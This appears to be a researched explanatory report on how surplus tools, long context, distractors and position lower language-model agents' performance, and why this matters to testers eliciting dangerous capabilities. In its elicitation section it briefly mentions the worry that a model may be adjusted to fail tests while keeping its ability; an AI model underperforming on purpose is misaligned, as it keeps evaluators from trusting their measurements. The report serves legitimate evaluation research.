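# Performance degradation of language-model agents from too many tools or too much context

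## Agents, tools, context and the assumption that more is better

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it produces a final answer. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web search or a program that edits files. Giving an agent more tools, more documents or more of its own history does not always raise its score, though it is an obvious way to try to improve the agent. Sometimes the score falls, even though the agent still has every tool and fact that the task needs. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, part of the current documentation for the Claude models, says that Claude picks the right tool less reliably once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, but gives no measurements to support that range. The evidence behind it matters, especially to people who test models for dangerous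 capabilities, because they want to know the most that a model can do, and giving it every available tool and document looks like a natural way to find out.

### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Before the model writes anything, the software around it assembles one long input from the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the definitions of the available tools, some facts about the environment such as the current folder, and the user's request. The software then converts this input into tokens, integers that each stand for a short piece of text. The context is everything the model receives at one step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at one step, including both the context and the model's reply.

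The model then writes either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request. Other software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In Codex, the software adds the request and the result to the previous input and sends all of it to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

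The input grows at every step, and the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. The tool definitions from step 1 are still there at step 50, along with every file the agent opened by mistake. An agent can make hundreds of calls for a single request, which may fill the window. Codex guards against this by compaction, which replaces the earlier input with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold.

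Changing the tool list during a run also makes the run more expensive. The provider can reuse computation from the previous step only where the new input starts with exactly the same tokens, and Bolin lists changing tools mid-conversation among the things that prevent this reuse. A developer who does not know in advance which tools a task will need therefore has some incentive to load them all at the start.

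### What a tool costs

A tool definition is text consisting of a name, a plain-language description and a formal list of parameters, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. The definition of a weather tool, for example, specifies a required location and an optional unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. Anthropic recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences and considers detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a tool works, so good definitions tend to be long.

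*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of a tool at roughly 200 tokens, so 100 tools take up about 20,000 tokens before the model reads the task. Tools in commercial use can be much larger. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives approximate figures for an agent connected to five common workplace services. The last column below comes from dividing those figures.

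| Service | Tools | Tokens of definitions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (team chat) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Definitions for 100 tools would take about 95,000 tokens at the average in the bottom row. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

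Tool definitions take up a fixed amount of context at every step, and the results of tool calls accumulate on top of them. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* warns that the two together can exhaust the window before the task is complete. In an example from the company's launch post for its tool features, someone asks which members of a team of 20 overspent their travel budget. The agent fetches 50 to 100 lines of expenses for each person and ends up with more than 2,000 lines of flights and hotels in its context, when the answer is only two or three names.

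Running out of context is easy to spot, but losses that occur while the window still has space are harder to explain. To locate them, it helps to separate three questions, as Repantis and colleagues do: did the model see the right tool, did it choose that tool, and did the call succeed? If the agent sees every available tool, coverage (the share of tasks for which the tools shown include the one needed) is as high as it can be. Any harm from the extra tools must then appear at a later step, for example as lower selection accuracy (the share of decisions in which the model picks the right tool from those shown).

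### Scaffolds

The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness, and argues that the agent's success depends on the pairing. Its early example is SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers substantially raised its score on a benchmark of real software bugs by redesigning the interface between model and computer, without changing the model.

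Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent scaffolds for *Harness Engineering*. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the smallest, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the bash command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and loads some of their definitions only on demand. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Barbaste and colleagues caution that such figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they don't prove that Claude Code's additional tools are useless. A command line can also start almost any program on the machine, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. A new tool may only give the agent a second way to do something it could already do.

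### Why testers want a ceiling

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several attempts, an agent scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A tester who skips them may report that a model cannot do something that a patient user will soon get it to do.

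Average performance in ordinary use is therefore the wrong measure of how dangerous a model is, because the model can be dangerous even if only one person in a thousand finds the arrangement of prompts and tools that makes it useful for an attack. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do with some improvement. First, somebody may modify the model, particularly if its developer publishes it or a thief copies it. Second, users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict the most that clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tests while keeping most of the underlying ability.

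Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one purpose of capability elicitation as setting an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by scaffolding it or training it further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix of the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Scaffolding and tools are among the measures it mentions.

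METR asks for the "best available scaffolding + tooling" and, where the tester has several versions, for the one that performs best, which need not be the one with the most in it. Its list of agent failures includes losing sight of the goal, struggling to use information from earlier in the context, and using one tool where another would have worked. METR divides failures into "spurious" ones, which the tester should repair or discount, and "real" ones, which count against the model if they survive a good-faith effort to remove them. It classes distraction as "real". If surplus tools in the tester's scaffold caused the distraction and nobody thought to remove them, the tester would mistake a limit of the scaffold for a limit of the model. METR said at the time that it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method and that its recommendations were informed guesses.

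### The assumption

If adding a tool or component never lowers an agent's performance, a property called monotonicity, then a tester needs to run only the maximal scaffold, which shows the model every available tool and component at once. The score is then an upper bound on the model's performance under any scaffold built from a selection of the same parts. Many people would probably assume monotonicity, because an agent can ignore tools it doesn't need. Extra tools plausibly don't reduce the set of actions open to the agent, but whether the model chooses among those actions as well as before is an empirical question.

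### Five things that change at once

Suppose a software agent has to fix a bug in an online shop that makes discounted invoices one cent too high. In the first configuration it has 5 tools, for searching the code, reading a file, editing a file, running a shell command and running the tests. In the second it has those 5 and 95 more, for the issue tracker, the team chat, the company wiki, the monitoring system, the customer database and so on. The model and the bug are the same. At 200 tokens each, the tool definitions grow from 1,000 tokens to 20,000. In this invented example, the agent fixes the bug in 70 of 100 runs with 5 tools and in 55 of 100 runs with 100 tools. At least five differences between the configurations could explain the drop.

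1. The context now contains distractors, that is, material which resembles what the agent needs but is wrong for the task. Searching the wiki for "rounding", the agent finds a page about the shop's previous payment system and applies a rule that no longer holds. Most of what the 95 tools add is merely irrelevant text, with nothing to do with discounts or invoices. The wiki page is worse, because it looks like the answer.

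2. The information that the agent does need has moved. In the layout that Anthropic uses, the tool definitions come before the developer's own system prompt. If that prompt contains the rule that the code must store all amounts as whole cents, the rule used to begin about 1,000 tokens into the input and now begins about 20,000 tokens in. A change in accuracy that results from such a move is a position effect.

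3. The input is longer. It carries 19,000 extra tokens at every step, and this could lower accuracy even if nothing in them misled the model and the rule about cents were exactly as easy to find as before. That would be a length effect.

4. There are more tools that look alike. Next to the original tool for running the tests there is now one that runs them on the company's build server, where they check the published version of the code and not the agent's repair. The agent calls it, sees the same failure as before and undoes a correct fix. Anthropic reports that wrong tool choices and wrong parameters are the most common failures, especially when names are as close as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

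5. The run has more steps. With 5 tools the agent opens the code at once. With 100 it first reads the ticket, looks through the chat and queries the monitoring system, and 8 steps become 20. If each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, then all 8 go right in about 85% of runs and all 20 in about 67%. A fall of that size needs no confusion about tools at all.

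The scores of 70 and 55 are compatible with any of these explanations and with most combinations of them. The causes also worsen one another. A wrong choice between similar tools adds an extra step, and the output of that step lengthens the context and pushes the latest test result further from the ticket that explains it. In the record of the run, a problem that began with tool choice can then look like a problem of context length. The 15-point difference is also a net figure. In some runs the chat may have led the agent straight to the change that introduced the bug, in which case the harm in the other runs was greater than the totals suggest.

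To separate the causes, a tester has to change one while holding the others fixed, which is difficult. The tester could keep the 5 tools and pad the input with 19,000 tokens of neutral text, so that the input is longer but the choice of tool is still easy. But wherever the padding goes, it changes the position of something else, so the test of length is also partly a test of position. The tester could instead replace the 95 workplace tools with 95 that have definitions of the same length but that no one would confuse with a code editor or a test runner. That removes the similar names, but it also removes the misleading wiki page. Or the tester could keep all 100 tools and count only the runs that took 8 steps, but that selects the runs in which the agent was not misled.

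Someone testing an agent for dangerous capabilities needs to know the cause of the score of 55, because it affects how easily a malicious user could raise that score. If the cause is the clutter, the user can delete 95 tools in a minute and have an agent that succeeds 70 times in 100. If the cause is the number of steps, deleting tools helps only to the extent that the extra tools led to the extra steps. A task that needs 20 steps with any set of tools will be as hard for the malicious user as it was for the tester.

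## Irrelevant and misleading text

An example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of how language models handle long inputs, shows how irrelevant text differs from a distractor. The model is asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. One sentence in the input gives the answer, which is to write every week. A sentence about the weather would be irrelevant. A sentence in which the author's college professor recommends writing every day is a distractor, because it has the right topic and form but answers a different question.

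A model can rule out off-topic text, such as a remark about the weather, from its topic alone. To rule out misleading text on the same topic as the question, it has to compare the details with the question. Many papers call both kinds of text "distractors", so interpreting their results requires checking what text the experimenters inserted.

### One extra sentence in 2023

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 grade-school maths problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added a sentence to each that doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Jeanne has five tickets and needs to know how many more to buy to go on three fairground rides. The added sentence gives the distance her neighbour travels to the bus station every day. They varied the topic, people and numbers in the added sentences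 to produce 58,052 problems, and tested models on a sample of 4,000.

Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Given one worked example of step-by-step reasoning, it solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with the extra sentence. An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised the second figure to 77.8%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The model solved only 6 of the 100 original problems whichever sentence from the sample was added.

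Part of the drop in accuracy may have little to do with the added sentences being irrelevant. Each problem had already been solved with at least one prompt, so almost any change of wording could have caused a few failures. This doesn't affect the comparison between off-topic and on-topic sentences, since both change the wording. Accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences and 63.1% with on-topic ones.

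The model could still solve these problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 solutions was right.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

Irrelevant text now has little effect on the strongest models' average scores. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) in front of questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. This test differs from the 2023 one, and random letters are probably easier to ignore than a sentence about Jeanne's neighbour, but 10,000 tokens of them did far less harm than one sentence did in 2023.

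Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the averages suggest. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for chance variation between runs. Other questions became easier. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was zero. Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering removed much, but not all, of the instability. Zhang and colleagues point out that a change at a single step may lead an agent to take an irreversible action, which a gain on another task does not undo.

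Some small models are also robust to irrelevant text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Several open-weight models, including qwen3.5-9b and gemma3:27b, still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules. Another, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64, despite its reasoning training. Neither size nor reasoning training predicted which models would be robust.

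### Distractors and reasoning models

Distractors remain a much larger problem, at least for the models of 2025. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on eleven benchmarks under four conditions: the task alone, and the task with a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. They removed cases in which the added text might help. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in per cent.

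| Benchmark | Task alone | Random document | Random chat | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, but an ordinary average of the same eleven results still falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with distractors. The harm varies widely between tasks and models. On MultihopRAG, another benchmark of questions over several documents, distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0%, but lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, only from 77.0% to 72.4%.

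In the customer-service row, a random chat history nearly halved the score, which weakens the view that irrelevant text no longer matters. The scoring rule may explain part of this drop. Lee and colleagues count a TauBench task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts, so a modest loss of reliability per attempt produces a large fall in the score. They also attribute a fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias to random text, but their results show 60.5% for the distractor condition and 90.0% for random documents.

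On clean tasks, an agent with retrieval and a calculator did better than the same model without tools, but it did worse than that model when any of the three kinds of text was added. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents trusting whatever a tool returns and carrying half-formed wrong conclusions into later steps. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also vulnerable to distractors in their own earlier output and failed to correct themselves.

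It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. It helped with pseudo-words, but with distractors, Lee and colleagues saw accuracy decline as the reasoning got longer. This may be because models also reason longer on questions they are more likely to get wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and found that Claude models were particularly prone to distraction by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models were more resistant. One possible explanation for the difference between pseudo-words and distractors is that a model can use a plausible wrong fact as a premise, but not random letters.

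Training also seems to affect how well models resist distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of irrelevant material to synthetic maths problems. Models were sensitive to it, but training on problems with strong distractors improved their accuracy, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Newer models may therefore resist distractors better than those of 2025 did, but none of these experiments settles this, because the test on GPT-5.5 used only irrelevant text.

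### Chroma's study of 18 models

Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out the relevant parts of a document collection so that the model doesn't have to read all of it. The company therefore stands to gain from a finding that long inputs work badly. It has released the code for its experiments, so others can check them. It reports most results as charts, so the study is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

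The 18 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the strongest were mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the experiments hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and ask a question that the needle answers. The haystacks were either essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham or research papers, and Chroma checked that they did not already contain an answer. It tested each combination of needle and haystack at 8 input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions.

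The distractor test used four near misses for each of two needles. In the example about writing advice, these are the professor's tip, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a classmate in high school, and advice that the author once thought the best but no longer does. Each input contained the needle with none, one or all four of its distractors. Each distractor is a single sentence, so the added length is too small to explain the difference in accuracy between the conditions. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the haystack got longer. Some distractors did more harm than others. In one set-up the advice from high school did the most, and the models' wrong answers drew mainly on that sentence and on the classmate's worst advice. With only eight handwritten distractors, the test provides little evidence about what makes one worse than another.

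Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could not find an answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but an agent that reports finding nothing can search again instead of going on to use a wrong answer.

Chroma also tested whether the needle's similarity to the question affected accuracy. It wrote eight needles per topic and measured how similar each was to the question by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In short inputs, the models did well even when the needle and question had little in common, so they could evidently connect the two. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that were less similar to the question.

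The needle's position made no notable difference in this task. It did matter in a separate test, where the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning, and their copies got worse as the run got longer. That test contains no misleading text, and its output grows with its input, so it is better evidence about the effects of length and position than about distraction.

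Averaged over the configurations, all 18 models were better at finding the needle when the haystack's sentences were shuffled than when they formed a coherent text. This is surprising, because a needle that interrupts a coherent argument ought to be easier to notice, and Chroma has no explanation for it. If this holds generally, experiments that pad the input with jumbled filler understate the harm that coherent documents do. Chroma also found that, in the essays, needles on a different subject from the haystack were easier to find than needles on the same subject, but in the research papers there was hardly any difference.

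### Why more documents help and then hurt

Distractors also explain a familiar pattern in retrieval-augmented generation, where accuracy rises and then falls as more passages are added. In these systems, a search program (the retriever) finds passages relevant to a question and places the best few in the model's context. Each additional passage may contain the answer or a near miss. Accuracy is roughly the chance that the passages include the answer, multiplied by the chance that the model then finds and uses it. As an invented example, suppose that 1, 5 and 20 passages include the answer 60%, 85% and 92% of the time, and that the model then uses it 95%, 88% and 78% of the time. Accuracy would be 57%, 75% and 72%. It falls between 5 and 20 passages even though adding passages never lowers the chance that the answer is in the context.

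Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, observed the pattern in four models of that period, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, using two retrievers. The stronger retriever had a relevant passage among its first 40 results for 90% of questions, and the weaker one for 73%. As they added passages from the stronger retriever, accuracy rose and then fell sharply or levelled off. With the weaker one, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly.

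Better search can make additional passages more harmful. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains this with the example of a perfect retriever, which always puts the one relevant document first. The model then has everything it needs after one document, and every further document is noise. With a poor retriever, the first document may be useless, and the model can reach the answer only by reading more. A strong retriever's wrong passages also tend to resemble the right one more closely. When Jin and colleagues gave models one correct passage and added wrong ones, accuracy generally fell, and it fell further when the wrong passages came from the stronger retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy held up when the added passages were random, but not when they came from the stronger retriever.

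The best number of passages can be small. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that performance peaked at three passages in one specialist field and five in another. Performance can also fall for reasons other than distraction. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy levelled off at ten passages, then dropped on two of the benchmarks because the model began returning blank answers.

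In all these experiments, more passages also mean a longer input. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) instead fixed the length, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied only the share of passages that were distractors. The distractors were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer. The rest of the input was either random passages or a repeated filler about green grass and blue sky. The study tested open-weight models on 200 questions per setting. With Qwen2.5-7B and the repeated filler, raising the share of distractors from zero to 10% caused 58% of the accuracy loss seen at 100%. If every distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. Most, but not all, other combinations of model and dataset also lost accuracy early.

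Gao and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. When a model produces a word, it distributes a fixed total of attention over all the tokens in its context, so passages compete for it. If a share *p* of the surrounding passages are distractors, the attention left for the correct passage is approximately

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

where *a* is the combined pull of the surrounding passages if all of them are filler, *b* is their combined pull if all of them are distractors, and *c* is the pull of the remaining text, such as the instructions. Distractors resemble the question, so *b* is much larger than *a*. Take *b* = 55*a*, close to a value in one of the paper's illustrations, and ignore the two small terms 1 and *c*. At *p* = 0.1 the denominator has grown from *a* to 6.4*a*, and the correct passage has already lost 84% of its attention. Replacing all the remaining filler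 with distractors can take away only another 14% of the original amount. Accuracy need not follow attention that closely, and in the Qwen case it did not.

The "first drop" in the title is also larger than it sounds. The passages are 100 to 150 tokens long, so an input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 of them, and 10% is about 100 misleading passages. The experiment shows that the early distractors in a very long input do the most damage, but not that a single one ruins it. Chroma's results are better evidence for the effect of one or four sentences.

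### Are these tests artificial?

One could object that these results measure the harm of extra text but not its benefits, because the experimenters filtered out anything that might help. A real agent's wiki or chat history often contains something it needs.

Some evidence supports this objection. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmarks on which models, particularly commercial ones that handle long inputs well, often do better with the full documents than with retrieved excerpts. Even text with no useful content sometimes helps. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) mentions a study in which adding random documents improved accuracy by up to 35%, depending on their number and position. In the pseudo-word experiment, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on graduate-level science questions.

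In the most realistic part of Chroma's study, however, every model answered questions about long chat histories markedly better when given only the relevant parts. The test used 306 questions from an existing benchmark, LongMemEval, and compared full histories of about 113,000 tokens with relevant excerpts of about 300 tokens. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap but did not close it. When asked how many days lay between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Because the comparison changes length, irrelevant text and distractors together, it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. It also favors the short version, because the experimenters already knew which parts were relevant, while software that has to guess will sometimes leave out the part that matters.

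Useful text can also mislead a model. Shim and colleagues found cases in which each of several passages led the model to the correct answer when given alone, but all of them together led it to a wrong one. Distractors are especially harmful when the answer is missing from the text. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that leaving out the most distracting passages in such cases helped models to abstain and halved the number of wrong answers.

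A developer can't tell from these experiments whether connecting an agent to the company wiki will raise or lower its score. That depends on how often the wiki contains the answer, how often it contains text that only resembles the answer, and how well the agent's model tells the two apart. The developer can only find out by running the agent with and without the wiki.

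## Position and length of the input

Some of the harm in the experiments above may come from the length of the added text or from where it pushes the rest of the input, regardless of its content. If so, a developer can't avoid the problem just by keeping out irrelevant and misleading material.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of position by changing the order of documents in the input. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. Each input contained that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the most relevant Wikipedia passages a search program found that didn't contain the answer. The distractors were the same wherever the answer was placed, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between positions.

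Models did best when the answer was at the very beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position looks like a U. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, could drop by more than 20%. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the paragraph containing the answer, and 56.1% from memory. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory. This comparison reflects distractors as well as position, since the model had no distractors when it answered from memory. The inputs were only a few thousand tokens long, which is less than the tool definitions of many agents today.

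A larger context window didn't help. When the input fitted in both the standard and extended versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, their performance curves were almost the same. GPT-4 scored higher but showed similar trends, though Liu and colleagues ran it on only some of the questions because of the cost.

"Lost in the Middle" also tested retrieval from inputs with no meaning that could help or mislead the model. Each input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. So even in 2023, the position effect depended on the model and the task.

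### Why the middle was hard

GPT-type models process each token with access only to the tokens before it, so when the question comes last, they process every document without it. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the material. Models then looked up identifiers almost perfectly, but their accuracy on questions about documents still varied with position in much the same way, so the placement of the question explains only part of the effect. Training models to follow instructions didn't cause the effect, because models without that training showed the same curve.

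Another result suggested that the cause came from the texts models were trained on. Position had little effect on encoder-decoder models, which read the whole input in both directions before writing, as long as the input was no longer than their training texts. On longer inputs, they also showed the U-shaped curve.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed that training on long texts never taught models that any position might contain something crucial. To test this, the researchers trained the open model Mistral-7B on questions that required information from one or more segments of about 128 tokens, located anywhere in a context of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They reported that the trained model largely overcame the loss of information in the middle of the context. Since they changed the training data and not the model's design, much of the weakness must have been learned.

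### Position effects in newer models

The shape of the curve has changed in later tests. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and placed the needed information at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally favoured the most recent text and had trouble with the middle and earlier parts. In long inputs, they often did better with the middle than with the beginning, although a few models, including Llama-3, still tended to favour the beginning. An agent built on a model that favoured recent text would have had the most trouble with the developer's instructions and the user's request, which come at the beginning, and the least with the latest tool result.

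Position made no notable difference in Chroma's needle test, which included models up to mid-2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's current flagship scored 100% on a retrieval test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so the model had no weak position in that test. In both tests the model has to find a passage, and position may still matter in tasks where it has to combine many facts. But a developer who keeps important instructions out of the middle because of the 2023 curve is relying on evidence about three-year-old models.

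### The same problem with more filler

The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of position, because a longer input usually contains more candidates for the model to confuse. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the problem fixed and added only filler, taken from Paul Graham's essays. They split each short problem into the evidence, which contains everything needed to solve it, and the question, then put the filler between them. They kept the evidence in one block at the start, where they assumed it would be easiest to find.

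In the simplest of the four tasks, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks came from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (short Python functions).

In a separate run, Du and colleagues tested whether the model could still find the evidence by asking it to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. They counted any deviation as a failure. The table shows the percentages for accuracy and exact recitation for two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3. The long inputs contain 30,000 tokens of essays.

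| Model and task | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Recitation, short | Recitation, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |
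| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

In the most striking case, Mistral could copy out the list of variables 99% of the time but added three of them correctly only 2% of the time. Llama recited the multiple-choice problems equally well with and without filler, but its accuracy was 24.2 points lower with filler. Mistral's result on MMLU doesn't support the paper's title, because its recitation fell by more than its accuracy did, so a failure to find the evidence could explain the loss.

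With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama had already lost 59 of the 85 points it would lose on the sums, although both models accept inputs several times longer.

The recitation check shows only that the model can find the evidence when asked. In the run used to measure accuracy, the model was not asked to do this, and it may have picked the wrong variable from a list it could have recited perfectly.

### Blank space and masked filler

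Even irrelevant essays may distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with blank space as filler. They also moved the blank space in front of the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

Finally, they masked the filler tokens, keeping their places in the input but excluding them from the attention calculation. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as with the short input, except that the two were up to 30,000 positions apart.

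The table gives the points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. Starting scores differ by a few points between some experiments.

| Model and task | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks before | Masked, between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
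| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Blank space reduced performance less than essays did in every row, so the essays did distract the models. But the losses with blank space are still large, and they remain when the evidence is right next to the question. The loss with masked filler is the most surprising, because nothing in the input was left to distract the model.

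Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some of the results are noisy. With blanks before the evidence, at 18,750 tokens Mistral's score on the sums was 3 points above its starting value, but at 26,250 it was 15 points below. Their text also gives Llama's HumanEval loss with blanks as 19.4 points, but the detailed results show 31.7. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain losses of 20 to 50 points.

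### Attention dilution

One explanation for a length effect is that attention gets spread too thin. The model gives every token it can see a score. A token's weight, which is its share of the attention, is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose that one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of *n* other tokens, and that these all have the same score. The weight of the relevant token is then

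e^10 / (e^10 + *n*)

Since e^10 is about 22,000, the relevant token counts for as much as 22,000 of the others combined, so it dominates a short input but not one much longer than 22,000 tokens.

| Other tokens (*n*) | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Unlike the distractors of Gao and colleagues, no single filler token in this example draws much attention. The harm comes from their number.

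A larger score advantage can prevent dilution. To keep its weight at 0.96 as *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the relevant token needs an advantage of 14.6 instead of 10. The difference of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, the factor by which *n* grows. A model trained on long inputs might learn to separate scores that widely. Real models also calculate attention many times, in parallel and in successive layers, and their filler tokens don't all have the same score. The arithmetic shows how the number of filler tokens alone could do harm, but it doesn't predict accuracy.

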